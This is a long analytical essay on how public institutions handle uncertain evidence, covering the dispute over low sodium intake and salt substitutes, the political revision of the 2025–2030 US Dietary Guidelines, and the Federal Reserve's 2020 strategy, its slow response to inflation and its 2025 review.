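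Researchers who use single samples defend them on practical grounds. *Sodium Intake and Incident Atrial Fibrillation in Individuals With Vascular Disease* covers 40 countries and argues that 24-hour collection was not feasible there. It adds that in one American survey only about 75% of people completed the collection, and that those who did differed from the rest in age, weight and blood pressure. This is a fair criticism of the smaller studies, whose participants may not be typical. But the formula's errors remain, and recruiting 100,000 people averages out only the random ones.

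Illness may also explain the J-curve. Sick people eat less, and doctors tell heart patients to cut down on salt, so a low intake can be a result of disease. O'Donnell and colleagues still found the J-curve when they left out people with known heart disease. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people can be ill for years before a diagnosis. On the evidence as a whole, an upturn near 3,000 mg looks mostly like an artefact. Whether there is one below 2,000 mg is unresolved.

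### Two official verdicts

In 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, examine sodium intakes between 1,500 and 2,300 mg a day. According to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, the institute's committee considered many of the studies flawed. The committee could not tell whether going below 2,300 mg helped or harmed the general population, and it saw possible harm to people with heart failure or diabetes.

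The worry about heart failure has since weakened. In the SODIUM-HF trial, published in 2022, doctors advised about half of 806 heart failure patients to eat less than 1,500 mg of sodium a day. Their intake fell to about 1,660 mg, compared with 2,070 mg in the other group, and after a year the two groups had similar numbers of deaths and hospital visits.

In 2019 another committee of the National Academies set 2,300 mg as the level above which people should cut down to reduce their risk of chronic disease. It gave more weight to randomised trials and distrusted studies that relied on single urine samples. The 2013 committee had asked whether people gain by going below 2,300 mg, while the 2019 committee asked how far down the evidence of benefit reaches. Neither found good evidence of benefit below 2,300 mg, though campaigners on both sides treated the two reports as opposites.

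### Two camps that rarely cite each other

Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, examined citations and co-authorship in 269 papers, guidelines and letters published between 1978 and 2014 on whether eating less salt prevents cardiovascular disease or death. Of these, 54% supported the idea, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when the two agreed. Few of the 643 authors had written with anyone who took the opposite view.

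A health department that wants a neutral summary would normally turn to a systematic review, in which researchers search for every relevant study and combine the results. Trinquart and colleagues found ten such reviews on salt, which used 48 studies between them. If one review included a given study, the chance that another review did too was 27%, and for randomised trials it was 15%. Reviews that favoured salt reduction included 44% of the studies that agreed with them, compared with 23% in the other reviews. Reviews that opposed it were just as selective, and an official who commissioned a review could probably have predicted its conclusion from who wrote it.

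None of the 11 guideline reports in the collection contradicted the case for less salt, although a third of the whole literature did. Officials may have ignored the dissent, or they may have weighed it and found it poor. Bruce Neal, who chaired the Australian division of a campaign group against salt, took the second view (Neal, 2016). He replied that almost every government and learned society with a position recommends eating less salt, and that the evidence as a whole supports them. He has a point, because counting citations cannot show which side is right, and a researcher who thinks single urine samples are misleading has a good reason not to rely on studies that use them. But doubts about urine samples don't explain why reviewers disagreed even more about which randomised trials to include.

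### What a lower average does under each curve

Governments mostly try to lower average intake by getting manufacturers to use less salt. Suppose a population has five equal groups who eat 2,000, 2,800, 3,400, 4,000 and 4,800 mg, an average of 3,400 mg, and that changes to processed food lower everyone's intake by the same percentage. The table compares the results under three curves, on a scale where 100 is a typical risk. On the straight line, risk rises by 18 points for every extra 1,000 mg, as in the pooled study. On the middle curve, risk is lowest at 2,300 mg and rises at the same rate on both sides. The last curve is closer to PURE's results taken at face value. Risk is flat between 3,000 and 6,000 mg, and below 3,000 mg it rises by 18 points for every 1,000 mg less that people eat.

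| Change in average intake | Straight line | J-curve, lowest at 2,300 mg | J-curve, flat above 3,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 to 3,000 mg | −7.2 | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| 3,000 to 2,300 mg | −12.6 | −6.7 | +7.1 |
| 2,300 to 1,500 mg | −14.4 | +4.7 | +13.5 |

Cutting average sodium intake from 3,400 to 3,000 mg a day lowers average risk whether risk rises in a straight line with intake or follows a J-curve with its lowest point at 2,300 mg. A government can therefore make this cut without deciding which curve is right. Economists look for similar hedges when their models disagree. If the J-curve is right, the fifth of people who eat the least sodium would be slightly worse off, because they already eat less than the ideal amount.

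The cut does not look safe under the theory in the last column. But if single samples overstate low intakes, the people whom PURE placed just under 3,000 mg were eating less than it estimated, and the true turning point is lower. That correction would move the last curve towards the middle one. Researchers who trust the formula would reject the correction, and they have a consistent case for leaving the American average where it is.

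A limit on each person's intake is also much stricter than the same limit on the population average. If everyone cut their intake by the same percentage, bringing the top fifth down to 2,300 mg would lower the average to about 1,630 mg, well into the range where the risk curves differ.

### Britain, the United States and the WHO goal

In 2003, Britain's Food Standards Agency began pressing manufacturers to use less salt, and from 2006 it published voluntary targets for dozens of foods. Average salt intake, measured from 24-hour urine, fell from about 9.5 g a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 g in 2011. Blood pressure and deaths from stroke also fell, though people smoked less and took better drugs over the same period. The government then moved the programme into a looser agreement with industry, and by 2018–19 average intake in England was about 8.4 g, well above the official maximum of 6 g.

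The industry's own recent figures look better. FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports that the salt contributed by branded groceries fell by almost a fifth in five years. The figure excludes restaurants and supermarkets' own brands, and people who buy fewer branded products may be getting their salt elsewhere.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first voluntary sodium targets in October 2021, aiming to lower average daily intake from 3,400 to 3,000 mg in two and a half years. More than 70% of Americans' sodium comes from processed and prepared food, which limits what advice to shoppers can achieve. The FDA's *Sodium Reduction in the Food Supply* explains that the approach is gradual because people usually don't notice cuts of about 10% and their tastes adjust.

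FDA's *Sodium Reduction in the U.S. Food Supply 2010-2022* describes early results as encouraging because 40% of food categories had met their targets or were within 10% of them by 2022. Sodium fell in more than 60% of packaged food categories and rose in 25%. In restaurant food categories, it fell in 35% and rose in 49%. But the comparison starts in 2010, and FDA issued the final targets little more than a year before it ended, so most of the change probably had other causes.

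In August 2024 the FDA proposed a second set of targets that would lower the average to about 2,750 mg. In comments posted by the American Public Health Association (APHA, 2025), health groups called the targets too weak and asked for a lower average and a maximum per serving. The targets were still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA was promising a progress report on the first set by the end of the year, according to *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods* (Crawford, 2026).

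The WHO's member states agreed to cut average salt intake by 30% by 2025. In 2023 the WHO reported that the world was far off track, with average intake at about 10.8 g a day.

### Replacing salt instead of removing it

Salt substitutes replace some of the sodium chloride with potassium chloride, which tastes similar and lowers blood pressure. In the Salt Substitute and Stroke Study, published in 2021, Bruce Neal and colleagues randomised 600 villages in rural China. The 20,995 participants had a history of stroke or were at least 60 with high blood pressure. Half the villages got a substitute with 25% potassium chloride, and the others kept using ordinary salt. Over nearly five years, the substitute reduced strokes by 14%, major cardiovascular events by 13% and deaths by 12%. The investigators found no increase in dangerously high potassium, but they had excluded people with serious kidney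 disease.

The salt-substitute trial is the best trial evidence in the field, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the curve. Participants ate about 350 mg less sodium and 800 mg more potassium a day, so much of the benefit may have come from the potassium. Their sodium intake stayed near 4,000 mg a day, far above the disputed range. So a health department can recommend the substitute without taking a position on the J-curve.

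In January 2025 the WHO suggested that adults who use table salt switch to substitutes containing potassium. The recommendation was conditional and excluded children, pregnant women and people whose kidneys may not clear potassium well. It also didn't cover the salt in processed and restaurant food, where most Americans get theirs. The FDA addressed part of that gap in October 2026. Legal standards for foods such as cheese, canned tuna and bread rolls had required or permitted ordinary salt but not substitutes. Crawford reports that manufacturers may now use substitutes in 139 of these standardised foods, but don't have to.

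### The trial nobody has run

A large trial that assigned people to different sodium intakes for years could settle most of the argument, but it would be hard to run. Suppose one group eats 1,000 mg less sodium a day than the other and, as the pooled study implies, has 15% fewer cardiovascular events. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, investigators would need about 1,200 events. Healthy middle-aged adults have about six per 1,000 people a year, so the trial would need roughly 43,000 people for five years. Also, few people can keep to a low-sodium diet for more than six months when the food around them is salty.

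The Institute of Medicine's committee therefore suggested trials in places where someone else controls the participants' food. In 2018 Daniel Jones, a former president of the American Heart Association, and colleagues from both sides of the salt dispute proposed running one in prisons. *Proposed research in prisons*, from Albert Einstein College of Medicine, quotes the warning in federal rules that prisoners may be unable to make "a truly voluntary and uncoerced decision". Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist who has taught in a maximum security prison, told WRAL that many prisoners would be glad to take part as a way to give back to society. Prison administrators told Jones that they would consider a proposal.

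Controlling a kitchen's salt supply may not be enough to improve health. *Cost-Effectiveness of Salt Substitute and Salt Supply Restriction in Eldercare Facilities* describes the DECIDE-Salt trial, which randomised 48 homes for the elderly in China. Some kitchens received a salt substitute, while others were to have their salt supply cut by 5% to 10% every three months until it was down by 40%. The substitute lowered blood pressure and reduced cardiovascular events, but the planned cuts did neither. *Experience with 2 years' intervention to progressively reduce salt supply to kitchens* recommends winning over kitchen managers first, supervising them throughout and testing residents' urine at every step.

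A prison trial comparing 3,400 mg of sodium a day with 2,300 mg would be easier to defend to an ethics board, but it wouldn't show what happens below 2,300 mg, where the official advice is weakest. Testing that range would mean feeding some prisoners perhaps 1,500 mg a day for years, which supporters of the J-curve think could kill some of them.

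## Revising dietary advice every five years

The law requires the agriculture and health departments to publish a new edition of the Dietary Guidelines at least every five years, so they cannot wait for a trial in prisons before they next give advice on salt. The current edition, published on 7 January 2026, keeps the existing limit on sodium but changes much of the advice on fat, protein and alcohol. It appeared after a new government had set aside the report of the committee that normally supplies the science.

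### The steps and who controls them

The 1990 law specifies little about how the departments should work. Under the U.S. Code, they must follow the preponderance of the knowledge "which is current at the time the report is prepared", and every federal agency must promote the result in its food and health programmes. The provision on the Guidelines doesn't mention an Advisory Committee. The departments first convened one in 1983, after a Senate committee asked for outside scientists to review the first edition. They can reject the Advisory Committee's report as long as the preponderance of the evidence supports what they publish instead.

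| Step | What happens | Where politics can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The departments choose topics after public comment | Officials can leave out an awkward subject |
| Committee | The two secretaries appoint outside experts, 20 in each of the last two cycles | Secretaries can favour experts whose views they like |
| Evidence review | The committee works for about two years, helped by a USDA team that carries out systematic reviews | Officials can tell the committee what to emphasise |
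| Report and comment | The committee publishes its advice and the public responds | Industry, campaigners and members of Congress lobby the departments |
| Drafting | Staff of both departments write the text, and federal and outside scientists review it | Staff can soften or drop the committee's advice |
| Clearance | Senior officials and press staff review the draft, and the secretaries approve it | Politicians have the last word, after the scientists have finished |

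According to Barry, each committee up to 2015 chose its own questions. The departments then began choosing the questions first, so that they could appoint experts to match them. This is sensible, but it also means officials set the agenda before any outside scientist joins.

### Advice the departments declined

The 2015 committee advised Americans to eat less meat and more plants, partly to reduce damage to the environment, and it suggested taxing sugary drinks. Some members of Congress wrote that it "had neither the expertise, evidence, nor charter" to discuss these subjects. The secretaries left both out, arguing that the 1990 law covers only nutritional and dietary information. They served in the same administration that had appointed the committee, so a change of government doesn't explain the decision. Their decision was defensible, because nutrition scientists have no special authority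 on a question of values.

In 2020 the departments rejected the committee's proposals to lower the limit on alcohol for men from two drinks a day to one and the limit on added sugar from 10% of calories to 6%. Someone who chooses nutritious foods needs about 85% of their calories to get enough nutrients. The 6% limit is added sugar's share of total calories if they divide the remaining 15% between solid fats and added sugars in the proportions Americans already do. On a 2,000-calorie diet, that is 30 grams of added sugar a day, compared with 50 grams under the 10% limit.

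The departments agreed that people should limit sugar and alcohol, but said the preponderance of the evidence did not support new numbers. They had a point on sugar, because the calculation shows how much sugar fits into a good diet, not how much is harmful. But the 10% limit, which dates from the 2015–2020 edition, had rested partly on the same kind of calculation. The departments apparently required less evidence to keep an old limit than to adopt a new one. Their refusal to change the alcohol limit is harder to defend. The committee had found "moderate evidence" that people who drink more are more likely to die than people who drink less. The exact limit is still debatable, but under a preponderance standard the departments only had to judge which way the evidence leaned.

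### The 2017 review

In response to the 2015 dispute, Congress restricted the scope of the Guidelines and ordered the National Academies to review the process. In their 2017 reports, the Academies criticised a cycle in which the committee worked for two years, the departments drafted for one, and two years of "relative inactivity" followed. They proposed using all five years and dividing the committee's job among three groups. One would follow new research and suggest topics, another would advise on technical questions, and the third would interpret the evidence.

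The departments did not create the three groups. They also declined to let an outside body screen nominees, citing time and cost, and declined to publish the names of provisional members for comment, citing privacy. They did begin checking nominees' finances before appointing them, and they added peer review of the systematic reviews, but used federal scientists instead of outsiders. The academies' 2022 follow-up credited them with explaining why they had rejected the 2020 committee's advice on sugar and alcohol. The 2025 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024) said it had also implemented many of the academies' recommendations. Most of the advice the departments followed concerned methods and disclosure, while some of what they declined would have reduced the secretaries' control over who serves.

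### Why the new government set the report aside

The committee submitted its report on 10 December 2024. The health department's disease prevention office, ODPHP, promised to use it as "a key resource" for the next edition. The public had 60 days to comment (FoodNavigator-USA, 2024), and Donald Trump took office before that period ended. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, commissioned a second review, which their departments published in January 2026 as *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*.

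The departments mainly objected that the committee had examined every question through a "health equity lens", considering race, ethnicity, culture and income as it read the evidence. They argued that scientists should first establish what people ought to eat, and policymakers should then deal with access and cost. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* argues that this context is essential to public health advice. The departments' principle is reasonable, but the lens cannot explain the committee's main conclusions about fat, because its advice to choose low-fat dairy and replace butter with vegetable oil repeated the 2020–2025 edition, which the first Trump administration published.

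The departments had a stronger case when they complained that the committee had set no clear limit on highly processed food. They also pointed out that obesity and diabetes had risen through more than four decades of federal advice. That rise is weak evidence against the advice, because few Americans followed it. In 2017–2018 the average American diet scored 58 out of 100 on the government's index of how well people follow the Guidelines.

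*The Scientific Foundation* lists what the departments did with the committee's 56 recommendations. They adopted 14, partly adopted 12 and rejected 30. The number rejected, which critics often cite, overstates the scientific disagreement. Several of the rejected recommendations concern what to call food groups, and others cover evening snacks and packaging. About nine concern saturated fat or the choice between plant and animal foods. The list marks each recommendation with a tick but gives no reasons, so it only partly meets the academies' request for explanations.

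### The second panel

Nine scientists, hired through federal contracts, wrote the new reviews. Their disclosures for the previous three years show that four had received money or travel from beef, pork or dairy groups. Three more had advised, led or founded nutrition companies, and two reported no financial ties. According to a petition quoted in George Washington University's *The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* (2026), eight of the nine had industry funding. The disclosures don't support that figure, though it may include older payments.

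The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2026), in *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines III*, found these ties startling because Kennedy had complained about conflicts of interest on earlier committees. His complaint had some basis. Barry cites a study that found ties to food or drug companies among 19 of the 20 members of the 2020 committee. The new panel therefore resembles earlier committees in having industry ties, but it worked differently. The 2025 committee presented its findings at seven public meetings, while CSPI says the new panel held none. Nestle reports that the new panel had three months to produce a 90-page report and a 418-page appendix.

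The National Institutes of Health assigned two outside reviewers to each new review. But according to a letter from doctors and researchers published by CSPI (2026), most of the new reviews were narrative reviews, in which the author chooses which studies to discuss, and most of these had a single author. Deirdre Tobias, who served on the 2025 committee, said the public could not tell who had written the Guidelines themselves or why the departments had reopened certain topics. The American Society for Nutrition backed the committee and asked for more openness.

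The panel also changed the burden of proof. It presumed that minimally processed foods are healthy, and required strong causal evidence, ideally from randomised trials, for any advice favouring highly processed ones. Observational studies could still count in other cases. Some suspicion of new industrial foods is reasonable, much as Hegsted thought the existing American diet should not be presumed safe. But the rule also favours butter over refined vegetable oil before anyone compares their effects on the heart. The rule is hard to reconcile with the departments' legal duty to follow the weight of the evidence.

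### What changed in the advice

| | 2020–2025 edition | Advisory Committee, 2024 | 2025–2030 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein foods, on 2,000 calories a day | 5.5 ounces | More beans, peas and lentils, less red and processed meat | 9 to 12 ounces, from animals and plants |
| Dairy | Low-fat or fat-free | Low-fat or fat-free | Full-fat |
| Saturated fat | Under 10% of calories | Under 10%, replaced with unsaturated fat | No more than 10%, with butter and beef tallow as cooking options |
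| Added sugar | Under 10% of calories | Continue to limit | None recommended, and at most 10 grams in a meal |
| Alcohol | At most two drinks a day for men, one for women | Consider the findings of two other expert panels | "Consume less" |
| Highly processed food | No separate advice | No clear limit | Avoid salty or sweet packaged foods |

The departments kept the limit on saturated fat but recommended foods that make it hard to meet. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* calculates that the limit is about 22 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet. A cup of whole milk, a pot of full-fat Greek yogurt and an ounce of cheddar, which make up the recommended three servings of dairy, contain 17 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds 7 grams, which puts the person over the limit before they have eaten any meat. Someone can follow both pieces of advice only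 by cooking with olive oil and getting most of their protein from foods such as lentils and fish. The departments' *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* acknowledges that scientists need better research on which fats are healthiest.

The new protein goal may be a smaller change than it sounds. The government's recommended allowance is 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight (EdNC, 2026), and the new goal is 1.2 to 1.6. But the allowance is a minimum, and many Americans already eat well above it. Frank Hu, who chairs Harvard's nutrition department, was more worried that the goal doesn't distinguish between sources of protein, since people who get protein from plants and fish tend to be healthier than those who eat a lot of red meat.

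In 2020 the departments refused to lower the numerical limits on alcohol because they found too little evidence for the change, and in 2026 they removed the limits. Like the 1980 pamphlet's warning against "too much", the advice to drink less is easy to defend but hard to apply because it gives no amount.

The new sugar limit of 10 grams per meal is stricter than it looks, because three meals allow 30 grams a day, or 6% of a 2,000-calorie diet. In 2020 the departments called a 6% limit unsupported. CSPI, which favours less sugar, says the appendices to *The Scientific Foundation* do not justify the figure.

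Critics liked parts of the edition. Hu welcomed the advice on sugar and refined grains. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, called "eat real food" and the advice to limit ultraprocessed foods excellent messages, but said the rest of the edition undermined them. The American Heart Association, quoted by Consultant360, feared that the advice on red meat and on seasoning with salt would lead people to exceed the limits on saturated fat and sodium.

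### Schools, Congress and the courts in 2026

Congress had already passed a bill to bring whole milk back to school lunches when the new edition appeared, and the bill became law a week later. The act also lets schools exclude milk's saturated fat when they check that a week's lunches average less than 10% of calories from saturated fat. In May, USDA extended both changes to breakfast (Federal Register, 2026). It made the rule final before taking comments, which the law allows for benefit programmes. The president of the National Milk Producers Federation, quoted in KLA's *USDA Issues Final Rule Implementing Whole And 2% Milk Options In Schools*, said that schools would otherwise have struggled to offer different milk at different meals.

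CSPI (2026) opposed the exemption for milk. The exemption weakens the limit on saturated fat considerably. A cup of whole milk contains about 5 grams of saturated fat, or 45 calories. A 600-calorie lunch that reaches the 10% limit without counting the milk could therefore get 17.5% of its calories from saturated fat and still comply.

Other changes to school meals will take longer. USDA's proposed rule of 2 December 2026 would also end deep-frying, according to ABC News, and stop schools from counting juice as fruit, according to Skinner. The public has 30 days to comment. USDA proposed the current standards in February 2023 and completed them in April 2024, but schools didn't have to change a menu until July 2025, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. So the 2020–2025 edition began to affect school food about six months before its successor replaced it. At the same pace, the new rule would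 first change menus around May 2029, after the next president takes office.

The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, sued both departments on 19 August 2026 to have the edition withdrawn. The Daily Intake's *HHS and USDA Face New Legal Challenge Over 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* explains that the suit relies on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires openness from outside groups that advise the government. WLJ, a livestock newspaper, quotes the suit's charge of a "procedural bait and switch". The outcome will probably depend largely on whether nine scientists working under contract count as an advisory committee. If they do, the departments should have filed a charter with Congress before the group met. A win on that point would show that the departments broke procedural rules but would not show that their advice on butter is wrong.

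### New evidence or a new government

Some changes to the Guidelines have clearly followed research. The 2010 committee called for more study of whole diets, the 2015 committee examined how they affect health, and the 2020 committee made them the centre of its report. The 2015–2020 edition dropped the numerical limit on cholesterol and added one on sugar, both on its committee's advice. These changes began under Barack Obama, and the first Trump administration kept them in its edition, probably because its officials thought the evidence supported them.

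School meal rules have followed elections more closely than the dietary guidelines have. USDA tightened the standards for milk and whole grains in 2012 under Obama and loosened them in 2018 under Trump, while the 2015–2020 edition of the guidelines was still in effect.

The 2026 changes on butter and full-fat dairy also look political. Two panels read much the same literature about a year apart and reached opposite conclusions, so new research can hardly explain the difference. A new government can still correct an old mistake, and many of the edition's critics think it did so with its advice on highly processed food. But that advice came before the science was ready. The health department proposed its definition of ultraprocessed food 11 months after telling Americans to avoid highly processed food, and Kennedy said then that "we need to know which ingredients and methods of processing"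 contribute to disease.

### What the deadline forces

The law requires a new edition by a set date, but not new advice. The departments could have repeated the old wording on fat and alcohol in 2026 while a second committee worked for two years. They chose to change it, so the deadline did not force them to publish numbers that the evidence did not support. A deadline can force the departments to give advice when Congress also names the subject, as it did when it required advice for pregnant women and children under two from 2020 onwards.

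The deadline limits how carefully new officials can replace work they distrust. Kennedy and Rollins had less than a year before the next edition was due, too little time for another full committee. But a regular deadline also has a clear benefit, since it makes officials review dietary limits they might otherwise leave alone for decades.

A bigger weakness is that a five-year cycle doesn't match four-year presidential terms. If the next cycle follows the last one's timetable, the current administration will appoint a committee in early 2028, and another president's secretaries will receive its report in late 2029. Those secretaries will be as free to discard it as Kennedy and Rollins were, and will have about a year to write a replacement.

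## Calling inflation transitory: the Federal Reserve's error and its reviews

The Fed also reviews its strategy about every five years, although no law requires it to. The FOMC completed its first public review in August 2020 and adopted a strategy for dealing with inflation that was too low. Within a year inflation was well above the 2% target. Officials expected the rise to pass and kept the policy rate near zero until March 2022. The committee rewrote the strategy in August 2025, and six months later the war with Iran brought a new energy shock.

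### A strategy for low inflation

After the 2008 crisis the policy rate stayed near zero for seven years. Inflation was mostly below 2% over the following decade, even when unemployment fell to 3.5%. Officials worried that low inflation would perpetuate itself. If savers and borrowers come to expect inflation of 1.5% instead of 2%, normal interest rates settle half a point lower, and the Fed has half a point less to cut in the next recession.

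The FOMC responded by adopting average inflation targeting. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes the 2020 statement, which sought inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After a long period of inflation below 2%, the committee would probably aim for a rate moderately above it. To make up for four years at 1.5%, for example, inflation would have to run at 2.5% for four years or 3% for two. But the committee never said which years it would average or how large an overshoot it would accept. At the end of 2021, inflation had averaged a little under 2% over the previous ten years and about 2.5% over the previous five, so the policy could support either more stimulus or less, depending on the period chosen.

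The committee also decided to respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than "deviations" as in earlier statements. Employment above the sustainable level had been a reason to raise the policy rate, because inflation would probably follow, but under the new wording it was not a sufficient reason. Officials had good reason not to act on NAIRU estimates alone, since those of the 2010s had repeatedly been too high. But a committee that waits for inflation to appear will act late because of the transmission lag.

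In September 2020 the FOMC turned the strategy into forward guidance, saying it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum, inflation reached 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% for some time. Two members voted against this, including Robert Kaplan, who wanted more flexibility. In December the committee added that it would buy at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it saw "substantial further progress" towards its goals. Officials also planned to stop buying bonds before they raised the rate, so even after they changed their minds about inflation, a rate rise would be months away.

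### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In April 2021 consumer prices were 4.2% higher than a year earlier, and the FOMC attributed the rise largely to "transitory factors". Its argument was reasonable at first. Prices had been unusually low in spring 2020, which exaggerated the yearly increase. Shortages had sharply raised the prices of a few goods, and used cars alone accounted for more than a third of June's rise in consumer prices. Wage growth and long-run inflation expectations looked moderate. That August, Jerome Powell warned that if the Fed tightened policy in response to a passing shock, the main effects would arrive after the shock had gone and would needlessly put people out of work.

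The table shows the FOMC's median forecasts for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) inflation, the measure the Fed targets. The figures are percentage changes in the PCE price index from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next.

| Forecast made in | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| March 2021 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| June 2021 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
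| September 2021 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| March 2022 | | 4.3 |
| June 2022 | | 5.2 |
| Outcome, revised data | about 6 | about 6 |

Between December 2020 and September 2021, the committee raised its inflation forecast for 2021 by 2.4 percentage points and its forecast for 2022 by only 0.3. Each time inflation came in higher than expected, officials treated the surprise as temporary. One such surprise is weak evidence of whether a shock will last, but three in a row should have made them doubt that it would pass.

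Pay figures published at the end of October 2021 helped to change Fed officials' minds. Employers' labour costs had risen by 1.3% in a quarter, the largest rise since the series began in 2001. On 30 November Powell told senators it was "probably a good time to retire that word", referring to "transitory". The Fed was still buying bonds in early March 2022, although consumer prices had risen by 7.9% in the year to February. It began raising interest rates on 16 March, with a quarter-point increase. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in June, and PCE inflation at about 7%. By July 2023 the policy rate was between 5.25% and 5.5%.

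### What caused the inflation, and what caused the delay

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, modeled wages, prices, and short- and long-run inflation expectations. In the model, wages depend on expected inflation, the amount by which past inflation exceeded expectations, and job vacancies per unemployed person. Prices depend on wages, energy and food costs, and shortages of goods. Bernanke and Blanchard removed one influence at a time and recalculated inflation to see how much each had contributed.

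Energy prices, food prices and shortages accounted for most of the rise in inflation in 2021. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its share grew and its effects lasted longer. The Fed was partly right, because the first shocks did fade, but officials were wrong to expect that nothing more persistent would replace them. Blanchard was also partly wrong. Early in 2021 he had warned that government spending would raise inflation by overheating the labour market. Inflation did rise, but at first mostly because of energy, food and shortages.

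The model takes energy prices and shortages as given, so it cannot show how much strong demand contributed to them. Cars, for example, can be scarce because factories lack computer chips or because government payments to households have raised demand. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves linked higher commodity prices to strong demand.

Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief package in March 2021. The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had warned that it was at least three times as large as the output gap it was meant to fill. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated in 2022 that fiscal support had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. The estimate is rough because the countries also differed in ways other than fiscal policy. Still, fiscal policy is a poor excuse for the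 Fed's delay, since officials knew the size of the package a year before they raised their rate.

In *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023), Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, put more of the blame on the Fed's strategy. They argued that the committee had given up acting early by committing to wait for both maximum employment and inflation above 2%. The Berkeley economist Christina Romer, quoted by Brookings, said the framework "almost didn't recognize" the possibility of very high inflation.

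Fed staff defended the framework in *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review*. Leduc, Paulson and colleagues (2025) wrote that "nothing in that framework" stopped the committee from responding forcefully, as it did from 2022. They also noted that inflation surged in most countries, whatever strategy their central banks followed. This pattern is good evidence that the framework did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence that it did not delay the Fed's response. The committee could legally have raised its rate at any meeting, but it had told investors in detail what would have to happen first, and breaking that promise would have made its next one less believable.

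Kevin Warsh now accepts part of this criticism. In his August speech at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said that forward guidance "might well have slowed the policy response" in 2021. He cited Christina and David Romer, who concluded that such guidance can be "a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". Guidance can also speed up a response. Once officials began to signal increases in late 2021, mortgage rates rose from about 3% to about 4% before the Fed had changed its own rate.

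The strategy and the guidance therefore explain the late response better than they explain the inflation. If the Fed had started raising rates in September 2021 instead of March 2022, with a lag of a year or more, most of the effect would have come after inflation peaked in June 2022. The peak would probably have been only slightly lower, but the labour market would have been less tight in 2022 and 2023, and the Fed might not have needed to raise rates so fast.

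### The fall in inflation

In June 2022 Summers said bringing inflation down would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, thought employers could cut vacancies without laying off many workers. Blanchard, Summers and a colleague replied that this had never happened. Waller turned out to be right. Vacancies fell from about 12 million in March 2022 to under 8 million in the autumn of 2024, while unemployment rose only from 3.6% to about 4.1%. By then PCE inflation was a little above 2%.

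This outcome is evidence against the view that correcting the delay would require a deep recession. Leduc and colleagues note that long-term inflation expectations stayed steady, which probably helped. In Cogley and Sargent's account of the 1970s, officials put off disinflation partly because they feared mass unemployment, so this episode is also a reason not to put too much trust in estimates of how much unemployment disinflation will cause.

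But the fall does not prove that the inflation was transitory in the sense officials had meant. They had expected it to pass while the policy rate was near zero, but it passed after they had raised the rate by more than five percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those increases. Inflation also never settled at the target, and prices did not come back down. Consumer prices rose by about 18% in the three years to December 2023, three times the rise that 2% annual inflation would have produced.

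### What the 2025 review changed

The second review included ten public events around the country, a research conference, ten staff papers and discussions at five consecutive FOMC meetings, according to Leduc and colleagues and the Federal Reserve's *2025 Review* (2025). The committee approved the new statement unanimously in August 2025.

| | 2020 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | A policy rate often stuck near zero | A "broad range of economic conditions" |
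| Inflation | Average of 2%, with overshoots after long undershoots | 2%, with no making up for the past |
| Employment | Respond to shortfalls | No mention of shortfalls; high employment need not raise inflation |
| Maximum employment | A "broad-based and inclusive goal" | The highest level sustainable with stable prices |
| When the goals conflict | Weigh employment shortfalls against inflation deviations | A "balanced approach" to departures from both |

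Powell said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant". He also denied that the word "shortfalls" had been "a commitment to permanently forswear preemption". If he is right, the wording misled many careful readers, including former Fed economists, and that is reason enough to remove it.

The staff's research gave a further reason to drop average targeting. In their models, the average target outperformed an ordinary 2% target when the policy rate was stuck near zero, the situation it was meant for, but most of the advantage disappeared if the bank also used well-designed forward guidance. Responding only to shortfalls made the rate less likely to hit zero but raised inflation modestly, and inflation could rise rapidly when supply was constrained.

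The FOMC kept the 2% target, which it had excluded from the review, and its plan to hold a review roughly every five years. Brookings notes that the committee did not say when it would use forward guidance or bond purchases again, or what it had learned from using them in the pandemic. Leduc and colleagues explain that expanding the toolkit had not been a recent concern. The omission was still strange, because the detailed promises about rates and purchases probably delayed the response more than the general statement did.

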